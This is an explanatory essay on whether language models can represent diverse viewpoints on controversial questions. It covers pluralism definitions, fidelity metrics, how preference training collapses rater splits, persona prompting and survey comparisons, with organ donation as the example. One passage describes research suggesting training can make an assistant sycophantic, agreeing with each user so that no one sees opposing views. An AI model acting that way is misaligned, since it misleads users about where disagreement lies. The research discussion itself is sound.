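# Can language models represent diverse viewpoints on controversial questions, and how far can debate tuning steer them?

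## What it means to represent a viewpoint, and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that developers have trained further to hold a conversation. People ask them controversial questions, such as whether to restrict guns or allow abortion, on which informed people go on disagreeing largely because their values differ. Researchers want to know whether a model can state the views that different groups hold on such questions or defaults to one view, and whether training can make it argue whichever side a user asks for. The wider aim, called pluralistic alignment, is to design models that reflect human disagreement instead of averaging it into a single answer.

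Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?*, used the statement "Organ donation should be mandatory" to show a model failing to take the side a user had requested, then tuned a model on staged debates to correct this. Mandatory donation, or conscription, means taking usable organs whatever the dead person or the family wanted. This goes well beyond most organ laws, which either require consent (opt-in) or treat silence as consent (opt-out). Hol (2025), in *Ethics and metaphysics of cadaveric organ conscription for transplantation*, says that no country practices conscription and argues that hospitals should start. On Hol's view, a corpse is a thing with no interests left to protect, while people on waiting lists die for lack of organs that families bury or burn.

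A teacher planning a class discussion might ask a model for the range of views on the statement. A student in a debating club wants a well-argued case for one side. A pollster testing a questionnaire needs a model that, when prompted a thousand times, agrees about as often as the public would. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced the names that most later work uses for these behaviours.

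The teacher wants Overton pluralism. In political science, the "Overton window" is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question $x$, Sorensen and colleagues define the window $W(x)$ as the set of all reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. A model is Overton-pluralistic when its response $M(x)$ contains every answer in the window and no others, so that $M(x) = W(x)$.

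Much then depends on who draws the window. If it is too wide, fringe claims get an equal hearing, which journalists call false balance. Hol's position, mandatory procurement, is hard to place. In *Governance quality indicators for organ procurement policies*, Rodríguez-Arias, Molina-Pérez and colleagues (2021) asked 2,006 students in seven European countries to rate four organ policies from 1 (fully disagree) to 6 (fully agree). Mandatory procurement averaged 1.84, compared with 4.68 for an opt-out law. With an average that low, at most 28% of the students can have chosen 4 or higher. The definition doesn't specify what share counts as a significant swath, and philosophers do defend the view in print.

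The debater needs steerable pluralism, in which the model receives a question together with an attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value, and must give a response that is consistent with that attribute or follows from it. Some attributes settle the answer. For example, the case for conscripting organs is mainly utilitarian, so a model that has to reason as a utilitarian has a fairly plain answer. A population rarely settles the answer, because its members disagree with each other. A model that answers for "Catholics" or "Danes" as if each were one person shows the group as more uniform than it is, which is called flattening.

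A model is distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as people in a chosen population are. Survey design and simulated populations require this, but it means that a harmful opinion held by a tenth of the population should appear in a tenth of the outputs. It is also far from obvious which population to choose for a general-purpose assistant.

That choice fixes the reference group, meaning the people whose answers or judgements decide whether a model has represented a view correctly. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field up to October 2026, treat it as a separate decision from the choice among the three pluralisms. A reference group may be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as women over sixty. Of the 70 works they collected, some from neighbouring fields, only 29 specified both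 a pluralistic goal and a reference group with real data behind it. Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues, for example, recruited their European students through university mailing lists and flyers. Of these students, 74% were women, and half studied health subjects, which was associated with more favourable views of opt-out laws. A model could match these students perfectly and still be badly wrong about Europeans, and the researchers themselves warn that the sample does not represent any nation.

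### How developers make an assistant

Developers start with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are random. In pretraining, they adjust the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection, most of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue a pamphlet against organ donation as readily as one in favour, but it is poor at following requests, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models as generally not yet suited to practical uses.

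*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses "post-training" for all training after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on curated instructions paired with good responses. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the gains from fine-tuning can be superficial, since a model may pick up the form of its examples without becoming more accurate. The same caution applies when the examples are persuasive essays.

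Next, annotators rank or compare several responses to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these comparisons to predict which response people would prefer. Developers then adjust the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they usually add a penalty to keep the assistant close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) also covers, skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant from the comparisons themselves. In some pipelines, another language model rates the responses, guided by written principles. A single score learned from many raters doesn't capture their disagreement, which is one reason to expect post-training to narrow the opinions a model gives.

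People can try to get other viewpoints from a finished assistant in a few ways. The easiest is to change the prompt, for instance by telling the assistant to answer as a retired nurse from Leeds would. A developer can also fine-tune the model further, as in debate tuning, or combine the outputs of several models with different perspectives.

### Group, stance and argument

The request "Give me the Catholic view on organ donation" combines who holds a view, which side they take and why they take it. A stance is the side a text takes on a question, for or against. An argument is a reason for a stance, and one stance may have many arguments. Li and colleagues separate stances from arguments in their data. Each of their 710 topics has a stance for and a stance against, and each stance has five one-sentence arguments, written by GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. The data does not link the stances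 or arguments to groups of people.

Country carries more information about people's views than the other usual demographic labels, but it is still a weak guide to one person's opinion. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) took human answers from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs, and changed one trait at a time to see how far the answers moved. Groups from different countries differed more than groups of different gender in roughly 92% of comparisons, and more than groups with different schooling in roughly 82%. *DVMap* (2026) examined answers from the United States in the same survey using entropy, a measure of how evenly people spread over the available answers. Entropy exceeded 1.0 on nearly half the questions, and a question at 1.09 had answers close to an even split. On such questions, knowing that someone is American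 gives a model very little information about their answer.

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how individual people would answer questions about politics, hate speech, toxicity and morals. Giving the model all the available demographic information about a person generally brought a small and statistically insignificant improvement. The exception was a set of American opinion polls, where party affiliation predicted a good deal. Showing the model some of the person's own earlier answers improved its predictions on all four large datasets.

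Organ donation policy follows the same pattern. Religious students in the European survey liked opt-out laws less, and the difference was statistically significant, but it was only 0.38 points on a six-point scale where answers had a standard deviation of 1.71. A model that learns only that a user is religious therefore has grounds to shift its answer slightly, but not to reverse it.

Knowing someone's stance also doesn't tell you their reasons for it. In *I am in favour of organ donation*, Clark, Coe and colleagues (2024) analysed 316 comments from health service staff who opposed England's 2020 move to an opt-out organ donation law, and sorted them into four themes and twelve sub-themes. Loss of autonomy came up most. Some staff thought that people without internet access would struggle to opt out, some distrusted doctors, and some doubted that such laws produce more organs. One respondent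 was happy to donate but wanted to keep their corneas so that they could see in the afterlife. Another, a long-registered donor, had left the register, furious at the idea that the government could assign organs that were a donor's gift to give. A model that opposed the law by citing only the weak evidence that it produces more organs would match these people's stance but leave out most of their reasons.

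The arguments a person takes seriously do not determine their stance either. Several of the English staff opposed the law because it would distress grieving families. Hol also takes this distress seriously but defends conscription, partly because the thought of a relative's organs helping others might ease the grief.

Research does not always distinguish stance control from fidelity. Stance control is how reliably a model's text takes the requested side. Fidelity is how closely the text matches what the people it is meant to represent say or choose. Li and colleagues score stance control. A model judge, meaning a language model that grades another's output, reads each text without knowing the requested side and estimates how much of it supports the statement and how much opposes it. A model can score perfectly on this measure without giving any reason that an actual opponent of mandatory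 donation would give, so checking fidelity requires data from those opponents.

### Formulas for the match

Where the reference group has answered a multiple-choice question, the simplest check is to compare shares. Total variation distance takes the gap between the model's share and the people's share for each answer $y$, adds up the gaps and halves the total:

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

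It runs from 0, when the two sets of shares are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. A distance of 0.1 means that a tenth of the answers would have to move for the two to agree. (Many studies report Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and uses logarithms. Its values are not interchangeable with total variation.)

A model's answers can be a small distance from a subgroup's and still seriously underrepresent it by omitting a view. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a subgroup that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model that gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that 10% of the subgroup chose.

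Averaging over groups can hide the fact that a model has swapped their views. Suppose two groups of equal size choose between A and B, and people choose A with probability 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. A model asked to answer for each group chooses A with probability 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Averaged over both groups, its probability of choosing A is 0.5, the same as people's.

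| | People choosing A | Model choosing A | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For Group 1 the distance is ½(|0.2 − 0.8| + |0.8 − 0.2|) = 0.6, and it is the same for Group 2. For everyone together, people choose A with probability ½(0.8) + ½(0.2) = 0.5. The model does too, so the distance is 0. The bottom row alone would suggest a perfect match. Wu and Bodhwani present this case as a mathematical possibility rather than something they observed in a real system, but it is reason enough to distrust a national average as evidence about anyone in particular.

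The same numbers show what can go wrong with steering. Suppose the model, with no instruction, picks A half the time. Told to answer as Group 1, it picks A 20% of the time. The instruction plainly changed the output, and a test that looked only for change would count this as success. Wu and Bodhwani's test compares the distance to the group's real answers before and after the instruction:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)$$

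Here $P_0$ is the model's default output, $P_{s=g}$ is its output when told to answer as group $g$, $P_H^g$ is what people in the group answered, and $D$ is a distance such as total variation. A positive $\Delta_g$ means the model moved towards the group. In the example, the default output is 0.3 from Group 1 and the steered output is 0.6 away, so $\Delta_g$ is −0.3.

The formula also penalizes caricature. If 60% of a group chooses A and steering moves the model from its default of 50% to 90%, the model has moved in the right direction but overshot. Its distance from the group has grown from 0.1 to 0.3, so $\Delta_g$ is −0.2. A positive value doesn't prove a good match, because a model whose distance falls from 0.6 to 0.5 scores +0.1 and is still wrong about half the answers, so the remaining distance should be reported too. Wu and Bodhwani add two sensible controls. The improvement should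 persist when the instruction is reworded, and the model should hardly move on questions where the groups hardly differ.

The survey results in these comparisons are estimates. If 100 people from a subgroup answered and split evenly between two options, the standard error on each share is five percentage points, so a distance of 0.05 between the model and the survey is very weak evidence of a real difference. Researchers can measure the model's answers by reading the probabilities it assigns to the options, sampling many answers and counting them, or asking it to estimate the percentages, and these methods can give different results for the same model.

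All of this is about which answer people pick. A model might match the frequencies exactly and have no idea of the reasons. For reasons, and for the range of views in an open-ended response, the usual approach is to compare sets. Let $O_H$ be the set of views that people in the reference group hold and $O_M$ the set that appears in the model's response. Then

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|} \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

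Coverage is the share of people's views that the model included, and validity is the share of the model's views that people hold. If the twelve sub-themes from the English staff are the reference set, a response with five reasons, four of them on the list, has coverage of 4/12, or 0.33, and validity of 4/5, or 0.8. Padding the response to twenty reasons, ten of them on the list, raises coverage to 0.83 but lowers validity to 0.5. Reporting only one of these measures would be misleading, especially since language models can easily pad their answers. Someone also has to judge whether two differently worded reasons are the same, because the formulas don't settle that.

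In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 participants in the United States to write down their views on three questions each from a pool of 60, rate how well responses from eight models represented those views, and vote on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped participants who voted similarly and counted a group's view as covered if its members gave a response an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. They found six views on gun control. A response that covered only two of them, the demand for stricter laws (held by about 61%) and a mixed position (about 5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighted by the number of people who held each view, it would score 0.66.

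The eight models, all now old, averaged 0.39 unweighted and 0.48 weighted. Pooling their responses, so that a view counted if any model covered it, raised the score to only 0.69. The score has no counterpart to validity, so it does not directly penalize a response for including views that no participant holds.

Other researchers take the reference set from what people have already written. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) extracted separate claims from natural discussions and found that a model covered fewer of them when the prompt revealed the user's own belief. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), a model judge decides which opinions a response expresses in this test. Using a model judge makes the test cheap to run, but the test misses any opinion the judge fails to recognise.

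Wu and Bodhwani found only four works that met their criteria and tested a range of views against real people. All four used a whole population as the reference group, which can be that of a single country, as in the American study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. None compared the range of views between countries or subgroups, or asked a model for the range within a particular country or subgroup. For example, none checked a model's account of the range of views among Catholics on organ donation.

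## Why training may leave one voice, and whether a model should speak for a group

Until someone runs such tests, much of the case that assistants narrow the range of opinion rests on theory. The most precise argument starts from the reward model.

### How a 60/40 split becomes one answer

Suppose raters compare two replies to the question "Should organ donation be mandatory?" Reply A says no, reply B says yes, and 60% of the raters prefer A. The reward model has to give each reply a single score. Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines how many raters prefer one reply to the other:

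$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If 60% prefer A to B, the gap $r_A - r_B$ is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. No information about the split has been lost at this stage, because anyone who knows the gap can calculate the 60%.

The distortion comes when developers train the assistant to score well. They maximise the average reward minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is a weight, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, and the trained assistant gives A with probability $q$, developers are in effect maximising

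$$0.405\,q - \beta\,[\,q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)\,]$$

The maximum lies where the slope is zero:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.405}{\beta}$$

With a weight of 1, $q$ is 60%, the same as the raters' share. With a weight of 0.1, the right-hand side is 4.05, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the assistant gives A about 98% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell prove the general result, which also covers direct preference optimisation, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). They report that developers typically choose weights between 0.01 and 0.1. The table applies the formula to three splits, each with a starting model evenly split between the two answers.

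| Raters who prefer A | A's share, weight 1 | A's share, weight 0.1 | A's share, weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, with no penalty, a 51% majority is enough for the assistant to give A every time. They also show that a weight of 1 reproduces the raters' split only if the starting model was even. At that weight, training multiplies the starting model's odds by the raters' odds, so if the starting model gave B 90% of the time, the assistant ends up giving A only 14% of the time, although most raters prefer it. At weight 0.1 the figure is about 86%. In two small models that Xiao and colleagues tested, the starting model very often favoured one of two sampled replies almost completely,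 possibly because the replies differed in length. Assuming an even start therefore simplifies the arithmetic but is a poor guide to real systems.

The formula also describes the end point of training, and developers often stop earlier, which softens the effect. They can harden it too. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many prominent projects reduce the raters' judgements on each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. A 60/40 split then enters training as 100/0, and no choice of weight can bring the minority back. (Their β is the inverse of the weight used here, so in their formulas a larger β means a sharper collapse.)

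Training a model to favor the majority view is reasonable when the minority is simply wrong. If 40% of raters miss an arithmetic error, developers want an assistant that sides with the other 60% nearly every time. Slocum and colleagues make this point about their own training data, where raters disagreed 37% of the time and much of the disagreement was probably noise. But the same training treats disagreement that comes from moral conviction no differently from disagreement that comes from inattention.

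In practice there are more than two candidate replies, and the reward model then does something slightly different from siding with the majority. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that, given enough data and a flexible enough model, the reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer a reply to each of its rivals. For example, a third reply, C, might discuss both sides. If 45% of raters rank the replies A, C, B, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 15% put C first and split evenly over the other two, then 55% prefer C to A and 60% prefer C to B, so C's Borda count is 57.5%. A gets 48.75% and B gets 43.75%, so C earns the highest reward although only 15% of raters like it best.

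Halpern and colleagues describe the classic complaint that this rule favours bland options over ones that people love or hate. How bad that is here depends on C's content. If C sets out the main reasons on each side, an assistant that gives C every time is no use to a pollster but might suit a teacher who wants the range of views. If C states only that the issue is complex and personal, it helps neither.

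Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users a little and hurts poor students a lot. If 80% of raters prefer to leave the grant out, the chatbot almost never mentions it, as in the table's last row.

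Developers also can't tell from a single comparison how much the rater cares. Halpern and colleagues note that if each rater makes only one, a population with no preference looks the same as one split evenly between people with strong opposing preferences. Under some technical conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell these populations apart. So developers could fix part of the problem fairly easily by asking each rater for more than one comparison.

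In a Malaysian study, *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three people judged three replies to each of 107 prompts and could accept as many as they liked. Many prompts were on matters where religion, language or region might affect the answer. On 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were each accepted by at least two judges, and a method that keeps only the top reply would discard the others. However, the judges accepted 65% of all replies, and if each judgement had been an independent random draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The results show that people will often accept several answers, but not that the discarded answers represent distinct outlooks. For that claim, the researchers rely on the judges' written explanations.

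Keeping disagreement in the training data can also affect other behaviour. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) tested five ways of combining conflicting ratings. It reports that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on its scale, compared with 0.158 for majority vote and 0.039 for using only the cases where everyone agreed. Toxicity doesn't measure range of opinion, but the result is evidence against the assumption that minority ratings are mostly noise.

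Two groups have tried to fix the training objective itself. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, one to preserve variety and one to keep the assistant close to its starting model. In theory, the right setting restores the raters' proportions, adjusted for the starting model. In practice, quality fell before they reached that setting, and a compromise gave the best results. Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with one that rewards variety directly. This made one small model produce gibberish until they restricted the change to replies that were reasonably likely under the starting model. The restricted version cut their measure of mismatch by 29% in one model and 41% in another, but most of the mismatch remained.

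### Does pretraining flatten groups?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, trace the problem further back, to the text models learn from and how they learn from it. They discuss researchers who prompt a model to answer "as a woman" or "as a blind person" instead of interviewing one.

They argue that such a model will tend to misportray the group. Web text rarely states its author's identity. Text that does name an identity is often about the group, and an outsider is at least as likely as a member to have written it. A prompt that names the group therefore steers the model towards what outsiders say. For example, GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a sighted writer might well imagine a blind person would. In the persona of a person with impaired vision, it replied that its perspective came more from sounds and words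 than from images of crowds at the border.

The weak step is the claim about who writes the text that names a group. Wang and colleagues give no counts to support it, and it must vary by group. They suggest that it holds best where outsiders do most of the explicit naming, as with non-binary people, or with white people, who seldom mention their own race. If so, a group that writes a lot about itself under its own name should fare better, and their human study did find the effect for some groups and not others.

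Wang and colleagues also object that identity prompts essentialise, treating an identity as a fixed trait that explains what a person thinks. GPT-4 opened replies with "Hey girl!" when prompted to answer as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when prompted to answer as a white man. Where researchers only want varied responses, Wang and colleagues recommend personas built on politics or behaviour. That advice fits the finding by Sorensen and colleagues that people's earlier answers predict their opinions better than demographic labels do.

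Their explanation of flattening is harder to accept. They blame cross-entropy, the loss that developers minimise in pretraining, because it "rewards models for producing the more likely text outputs", which they say erases differences within a group. But cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Suppose 60% of the texts that follow some prompt oppose mandatory donation and 40% support it. A model that predicts opposition with probability $q$ has an average loss of

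$$-\,[\,0.6\ln q + 0.4\ln(1-q)\,]$$

The loss is 0.67 at $q$ = 0.6 and 1.58 at $q$ = 0.98. It grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1, because the model gives almost no probability to texts that keep appearing in training. Pretraining therefore penalizes the narrowing that Wang and colleagues attribute to it.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) turn this into a bound in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two responses to the same prompt are the same. For the 60/40 texts it is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and for a 98/2 model it is 0.96. They prove that the model's collision probability differs from the true one by at most the square root of its excess loss, which is its loss above the lowest possible. A model that has learned its data well therefore can't be much less varied than those data. For the 60/40 texts,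 if the excess loss is 0.01, the model's collision probability can't go above 0.62.

A model that has learned the range of views imperfectly can still show too much variety or too little. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains that models are trained to add one piece of text to genuine writing, but when they generate text they build on their own output, so errors accumulate. It cites earlier work that found too much variety as text grew longer, which is the opposite of flattening.

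Decoding, the procedure that picks actual words from the model's probabilities, accounts for some narrowing. If the software always takes the most probable option, a model that gives answer A a 60% probability and answer B 40% will answer A every time. Sampling at a "temperature" below 1 has a milder effect. At 0.6, a 60/40 choice between single words becomes 66/34. At 1, the software samples from the probabilities unchanged. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and still found flat responses, so decoding does not explain their result.

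Post-training is the more likely cause. All four models that Wang and colleagues studied had been through some form of it, including one whose developer had removed moralising replies from its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4's stated confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives theoretical reasons to expect such a match after cross-entropy training. Its theory gives no reason to expect one after training on rewards or preferences, but does not rule one out. Both papers concern questions with right answers, so they apply to opinions only by analogy. Wang and colleagues think that alignment training probably explains why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave especially flat responses. Their general claim covers only models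 trained to maximise the likelihood of online text, not models pretrained on human feedback or on data that link texts to their authors' identities.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures how much variety each training stage removes from Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish its intermediate versions. It compares the meanings of 16 sampled responses to each prompt. In the line that became the ordinary assistant, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% of the base model's variety, direct preference optimisation another 23% and reinforcement learning 5%. In the line trained to reason at length before answering, supervised fine-tuning alone removed 62%, and later stages changed little. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, the reasoning line lost 78%.

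The largest loss of variety came before any preference data entered, during supervised training, which uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. The reasoning line learned from responses written by just two other models, and a model that closely fits a narrow source will be narrow. Another version that skipped both supervised and preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the variety.

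The Olmo results don't test the 60/40 argument directly, because the final stage rewarded answers that a program could check, and no human raters voted on opinions. Similar wording also doesn't mean a single stance. On PRISM, the reasoning model's 16 responses often contradicted one another despite their similar wording, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing several positions or was just inconsistent.

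If narrow data cause much of the flattening, broader data should reverse it. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small assistants on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. A ratio of 2.9 means the model's answers are spread over about a third as many effective choices as people's. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level on all three surveys. But a model can match the human collision probability without matching people's opinions. If 60% of people answer A to a two-option question and a model gives that answer 40% of the time, both have a collision probability of 0.52.

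The part of the flattening argument that still holds is about the training data. Pretraining aims to match the mix of texts on the web, which is not the mix of opinions in a population, and better decoding won't recover views that nobody wrote down. Wang and colleagues cite a figure that 37% of people worldwide had never been online.

### Speaking for people who did not choose the speaker

Even if a model can describe a group accurately, it might be wrong for the model to speak for that group. Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, considers the same problem for human speakers, asking whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged, and by what criteria. Some feminists had concluded that it never is. Alcoff thinks that always speaking only for oneself goes too far, because it can abandon people who need an advocate. Alcoff argues that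 speakers should instead examine why they want to speak, consider how their social position affects what listeners hear, accept responsibility for what they say, and look at the effects of their words.

*Speaking for Others*, a 2024 book by Wendy Salkin, studies people who represent a group without having been elected or formally chosen. A central example is Booker T. Washington, whom presidents and governors treated as the voice of Black Americans. Salkin argues that an audience makes someone an informal representative by attributing the person's words to the group, treating the person as a credible source on what the group wants, relying on what they say about it, or inviting them to stand in for it. This can happen without the person intending it or the group agreeing to it. *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, a Stanford University interview about the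 book, gives the example of a sole Black person in a room whom everyone treats as speaking for all Black people.

Salkin writes about people, and it is debatable whether a program can be a representative. But a user who asks an assistant what Catholics think of organ donation, and believes the reply, is relying on it in the way that makes a human speaker a representative. This holds even if the reply opens with a disclaimer, so developers can't avoid the issue just by stating that the assistant speaks for nobody.

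Salkin says that before an audience treats someone as speaking for a group, it should have reason to think that the person knows enough, is willing, and has or would have the group's authorization, and that no other objection stands. Willingness makes little sense for a model. Knowledge here means fidelity to the group's views, which researchers can test. The main problem is that a model lacks authorization, and on Salkin's account only an authorized representative can make concessions for a group. For example, an assistant might write that Catholics would accept an opt-out law if families kept a veto. That is a fair prediction and may be true, but in a negotiation it would be a concession that no Catholic had agreed to.

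Salkin also holds that people who represent oppressed or marginalised groups have a duty to consult them, be open, welcome criticism and tolerate dissent. A deployed assistant consults nobody, so its developer would have to take on these duties. Wang and colleagues describe what can happen when outsiders speak for a group without meeting such duties. Relatives and carers of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people themselves asked for accommodation and less stigma.

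Yet Salkin does not require representatives to belong to the group. An outsider may speak when members can't be present, when speaking would burden them unfairly or expose them to serious harm, when the audience would discount what they say, or when they ask for an outsider. Some of these cases suit a model rather well. A teacher could ask an assistant for the range of Muslim views on organ donation instead of turning to the one Muslim pupil in the class. Someone who has left a strict religious community could have an assistant present the case against it without revealing that they are one of its critics. It is more uncomfortable to use a model because the audience would discount members, since trusting a machine over the people it describes is a fault that the machine may make worse.

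The strongest argument for letting a model take sides is that it can help people argue for their own views without speaking for a group. A nurse who opposes England's opt-out law, for example, may want help writing to a member of parliament. The nurse holds the view, can strike out anything that misstates it, and signs the letter. Stance control matters far more here than fidelity to a group, and the objections that Alcoff and Salkin consider hardly apply. If assistants argued the majority's side well and the minority's badly, people with unpopular views would get worse help with their letters than everyone else.

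Declining to represent minorities is not neutral either, because the assistant still answers questions, and if training has amplified the majority's view, its answers carry that view. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, argues that popular support does not make a policy just, and that a single moderate answer can hide several camps with incompatible values. Neuman wants systems that state the competing positions accurately and also protect people from abuse by majorities. These aims can conflict. If the college chatbot matched its raters' proportions, it would mention the Pell Grant to one student in five, whatever their income, when it would do better to ask what the student's family earns.

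*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) studies a narrower form of representation, in which a model stands in for one absent person in a group that is trying to reach a consensus. This is easier to defend than having a model speak for "women" or "the working class", because the person can give permission and check the result, and no one can do either on behalf of a whole group.

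False balance remains a worry, since an answer with one paragraph for each side can make a fringe position look like half of informed opinion. One remedy is to say how many people hold each view. It also helps to separate the factual parts of a dispute from the rest. For example, an assistant should report the evidence on whether opt-out laws produce more organs, even if many people believe otherwise, but no study will settle whether the state may take organs without consent. Someone must still decide which parts count as factual, and partisans often disagree about that.

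Steering a model toward each user's view can also defeat the purpose of representing everyone. Suppose 60% of users favour A, 40% favour B, and an assistant agrees with each of them. Its answers as a whole match the population exactly (a total variation distance of zero), but no user sees the opposing view. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that training on ratings is likely to produce this, because raters sometimes prefer well-written agreement to correct disagreement. The paper's criterion is whether disagreement stays visible in the response a particular user reads. A reply to someone who is still making up their mind should probably present both sides, though the nurse's letter to parliament need not.

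## Comparisons with opinion surveys

Opinion surveys are the most readily available evidence on whether models narrow the range of opinion, because they record which answers thousands of people chose from a fixed list. Researchers give a model a survey question with its options, collect its answers, and compare how often it chose each option with how often the survey's respondents did. Without further context in the prompt, this shows whose opinions the model's default answers most resemble. Researchers can also add a persona before the question, such as "You are a 67-year-old widow from Ohio", and compare the answers with those of real respondents who fit the description.

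### Silicon sampling and the first tests

Since a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, researchers have used the term silicon sampling for replacing survey respondents with a model given persona prompts. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that Argyle's team gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the demographic details of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The model's answers showed a spread of opinions similar to the participants' own. In the hardest test, the prompt also included eleven answers from one participant, and the model supplied a twelfth. Even then, the team compared patterns across the whole sample and did not check whether the model got individual people's answers right. The method spread quickly because surveys are getting more expensive and fewer people agree to take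 them.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They scored how closely the models' answers matched people's from 0 to 1, taking account of the order of the options, so "a fair amount" counts as closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" does. On most topics, the models' default answers were about as far from the American public's as Democrats' answers on climate change are from Republicans'. Models tuned on human feedback shifted towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of them, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. All nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

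Santurkar and colleagues tested persona prompts that stated the group as an answer to an earlier survey question, as a line of biography, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member. The prompts moved most models towards the group, but the gains were modest, and the prompts solved none of the problems found in the default answers. Political leanings were also inconsistent, as models that were liberal on most topics gave conservative answers on religion.

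A model can score high on this measure without having learned anything about the people surveyed. In the same tests, ada, OpenAI's small untuned model, scored higher than text-davinci-003 for every ideological group, from the very conservative (0.811 against 0.661) to the very liberal (0.791 against 0.711). This is probably because ada spread its probability more evenly. If people split 40/30/20/10 over four ordered options, a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.83, while a model that always picks the most popular answer scores 0.67. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found the same effect in *Speak vs. Know* when they ranked 66 countries and regions by how well one model matched them. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text, because Mongolians' answers were spread nearly evenly over the options.

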